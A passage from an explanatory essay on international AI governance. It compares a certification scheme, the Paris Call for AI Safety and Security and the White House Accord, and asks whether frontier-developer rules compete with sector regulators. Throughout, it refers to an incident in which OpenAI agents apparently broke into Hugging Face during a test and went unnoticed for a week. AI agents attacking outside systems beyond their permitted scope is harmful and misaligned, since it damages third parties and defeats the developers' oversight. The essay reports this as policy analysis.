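3. Certified countries ban imports of goods if anyone used AI from an uncertified country to make them.
4. They can also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

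Such an organisation would need far fewer intrusive inspections than an IAEA for AI, because national officials would do most of the checking inside companies. It would also cover risks that sector regulators miss. If the standards required governments to supervise dangerous tests, a country that let its developers run them unsupervised could lose its certificate before any product went on sale. Trager and his colleagues left military AI out, which makes the plan easier to accept but leaves a government free to run the same tests in a military laboratory.

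The Financial Action Task Force shows how much pressure such a body can apply without a treaty. A group of rich countries set it up in 1989. Its members assess one another's controls on money laundering, and it publishes lists of countries whose controls are poor. Banks elsewhere then check payments from those countries more closely because of the risk. These checks are expensive enough that many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists.

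In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends this and other models. Under the OECD's treaty against bribery, experts draft an assessment of each country, and members approve it if no more than one objects, so a country can't block criticism of itself. Members can also meet the standard with different laws as long as the results are comparable, which would help if one country licensed its AI developers and another made them liable for damage.

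She also sees the shortage of comparable AI regulators as an obstacle. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common rules, works because the officials who attend have similar jobs at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she writes that none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies. The European Commission now has such powers over developers, but it would find few counterparts to negotiate with.

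The United States would be the hardest case for Trager's plan. It trains many of the leading models but has no general federal law on frontier developers, so honest assessors might refuse it a certificate. Other countries would then have to ban American AI and everything made with it, which would hurt their own hospitals and banks first, and they would have few AI chips to withhold from it. When Trump returned to office, he withdrew the United States from a similar arrangement, the global minimum tax on large companies that countries agreed on through the OECD in 2021.

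Even if governments were willing, officials would struggle to enforce the import ban. A foreign inspector can see which airline an aircraft belongs to, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design part of a car. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold under their own name.

### Two voluntary agreements

The main international agreement since the attack has no certificates or penalties. On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains several promises that bear directly on what happened in July:

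- Developers will build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use".
- They will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and support testing by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate".
- Governments and companies will classify incidents in the same way and warn one another of serious ones, including attacks on computers and losses of control over AI.
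- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.
- Signatories will develop common methods for evaluating models and publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared collection.

The promise about internal use goes further than sector regulators' rules because it covers models not yet sold. But a shutdown switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack to discover that its agents were responsible. The promise to share warnings might have shortened that delay, since Hugging Face could have asked every signatory to check its own systems.

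It is less clear which governments made these promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

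The shorter list of governments is probably right. The three extra countries all took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch government may have counted everyone who attended. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) also counted six governments and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration remains open, so others may have joined since.

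The texts differ too. The French and Dutch versions name verification among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian version omits the word. None of the signatories has said who would carry out the verification.

The French group CeSIA said that the Call lacked enforcement power, and the signatories set no shared limits on acceptable risk. A developer can therefore disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

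Google and Meta had signed another agreement six weeks earlier. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports.

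The Accord covers more of the leading American developers than the Paris Call does, and its commitment to an external auditor is firmer than the Paris Call's support for testing "where appropriate". But the Accord gives other governments no role, so a country whose hospitals had suffered an attack would have no promise of a warning. The Paris Call offers such a warning, but only from the companies that signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have signed both.

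Both agreements can still be useful if courts or regulators later hold companies to them. A company that announces a safety measure and does not carry it out may be breaking existing laws against deceiving customers or investors. Lawmakers can also make a common voluntary practice mandatory with less resistance, because companies can hardly call it impossible. SB 53, for example, required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that many already had.

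### Whether the two approaches compete

Horowitz and Kahn worry that a new body would take effort away from existing regulators, and they are right about staff. The engineers who can judge whether a sandbox is secure are often the same ones the FDA needs to assess a diagnostic program.

But the two kinds of regulation deal with different failures, so spending on one does not replace the other. Even a flawless bank examination would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and an inspector at OpenAI could not have told whether a lending model treats applicants fairly.

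Rules for developers can make sector regulators' work easier. The FDA and the banks depend on what a model's supplier chooses to tell them, whereas the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to explain its abilities and limits to the businesses that build on it. If a central body tested the model once and shared the results, hundreds of banks and device makers would not have to repeat the same basic tests. They would still have to test their own products, because a model that is safe in general may be bad at reading X-rays.

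None of this requires an IAEA for AI. Horowitz and Kahn could accept a national law on frontier developers and still object to the nuclear model, because the attack on Hugging Face was a failure inside OpenAI, an American company that American authorities could have inspected if Congress had told them to. An international arrangement would matter more if the victim were abroad. If the agents had broken into a Kenyan bank, Kenyan regulators could have examined the bank's defences, but they would have had no authority over OpenAI's tests and no right to hear about them.
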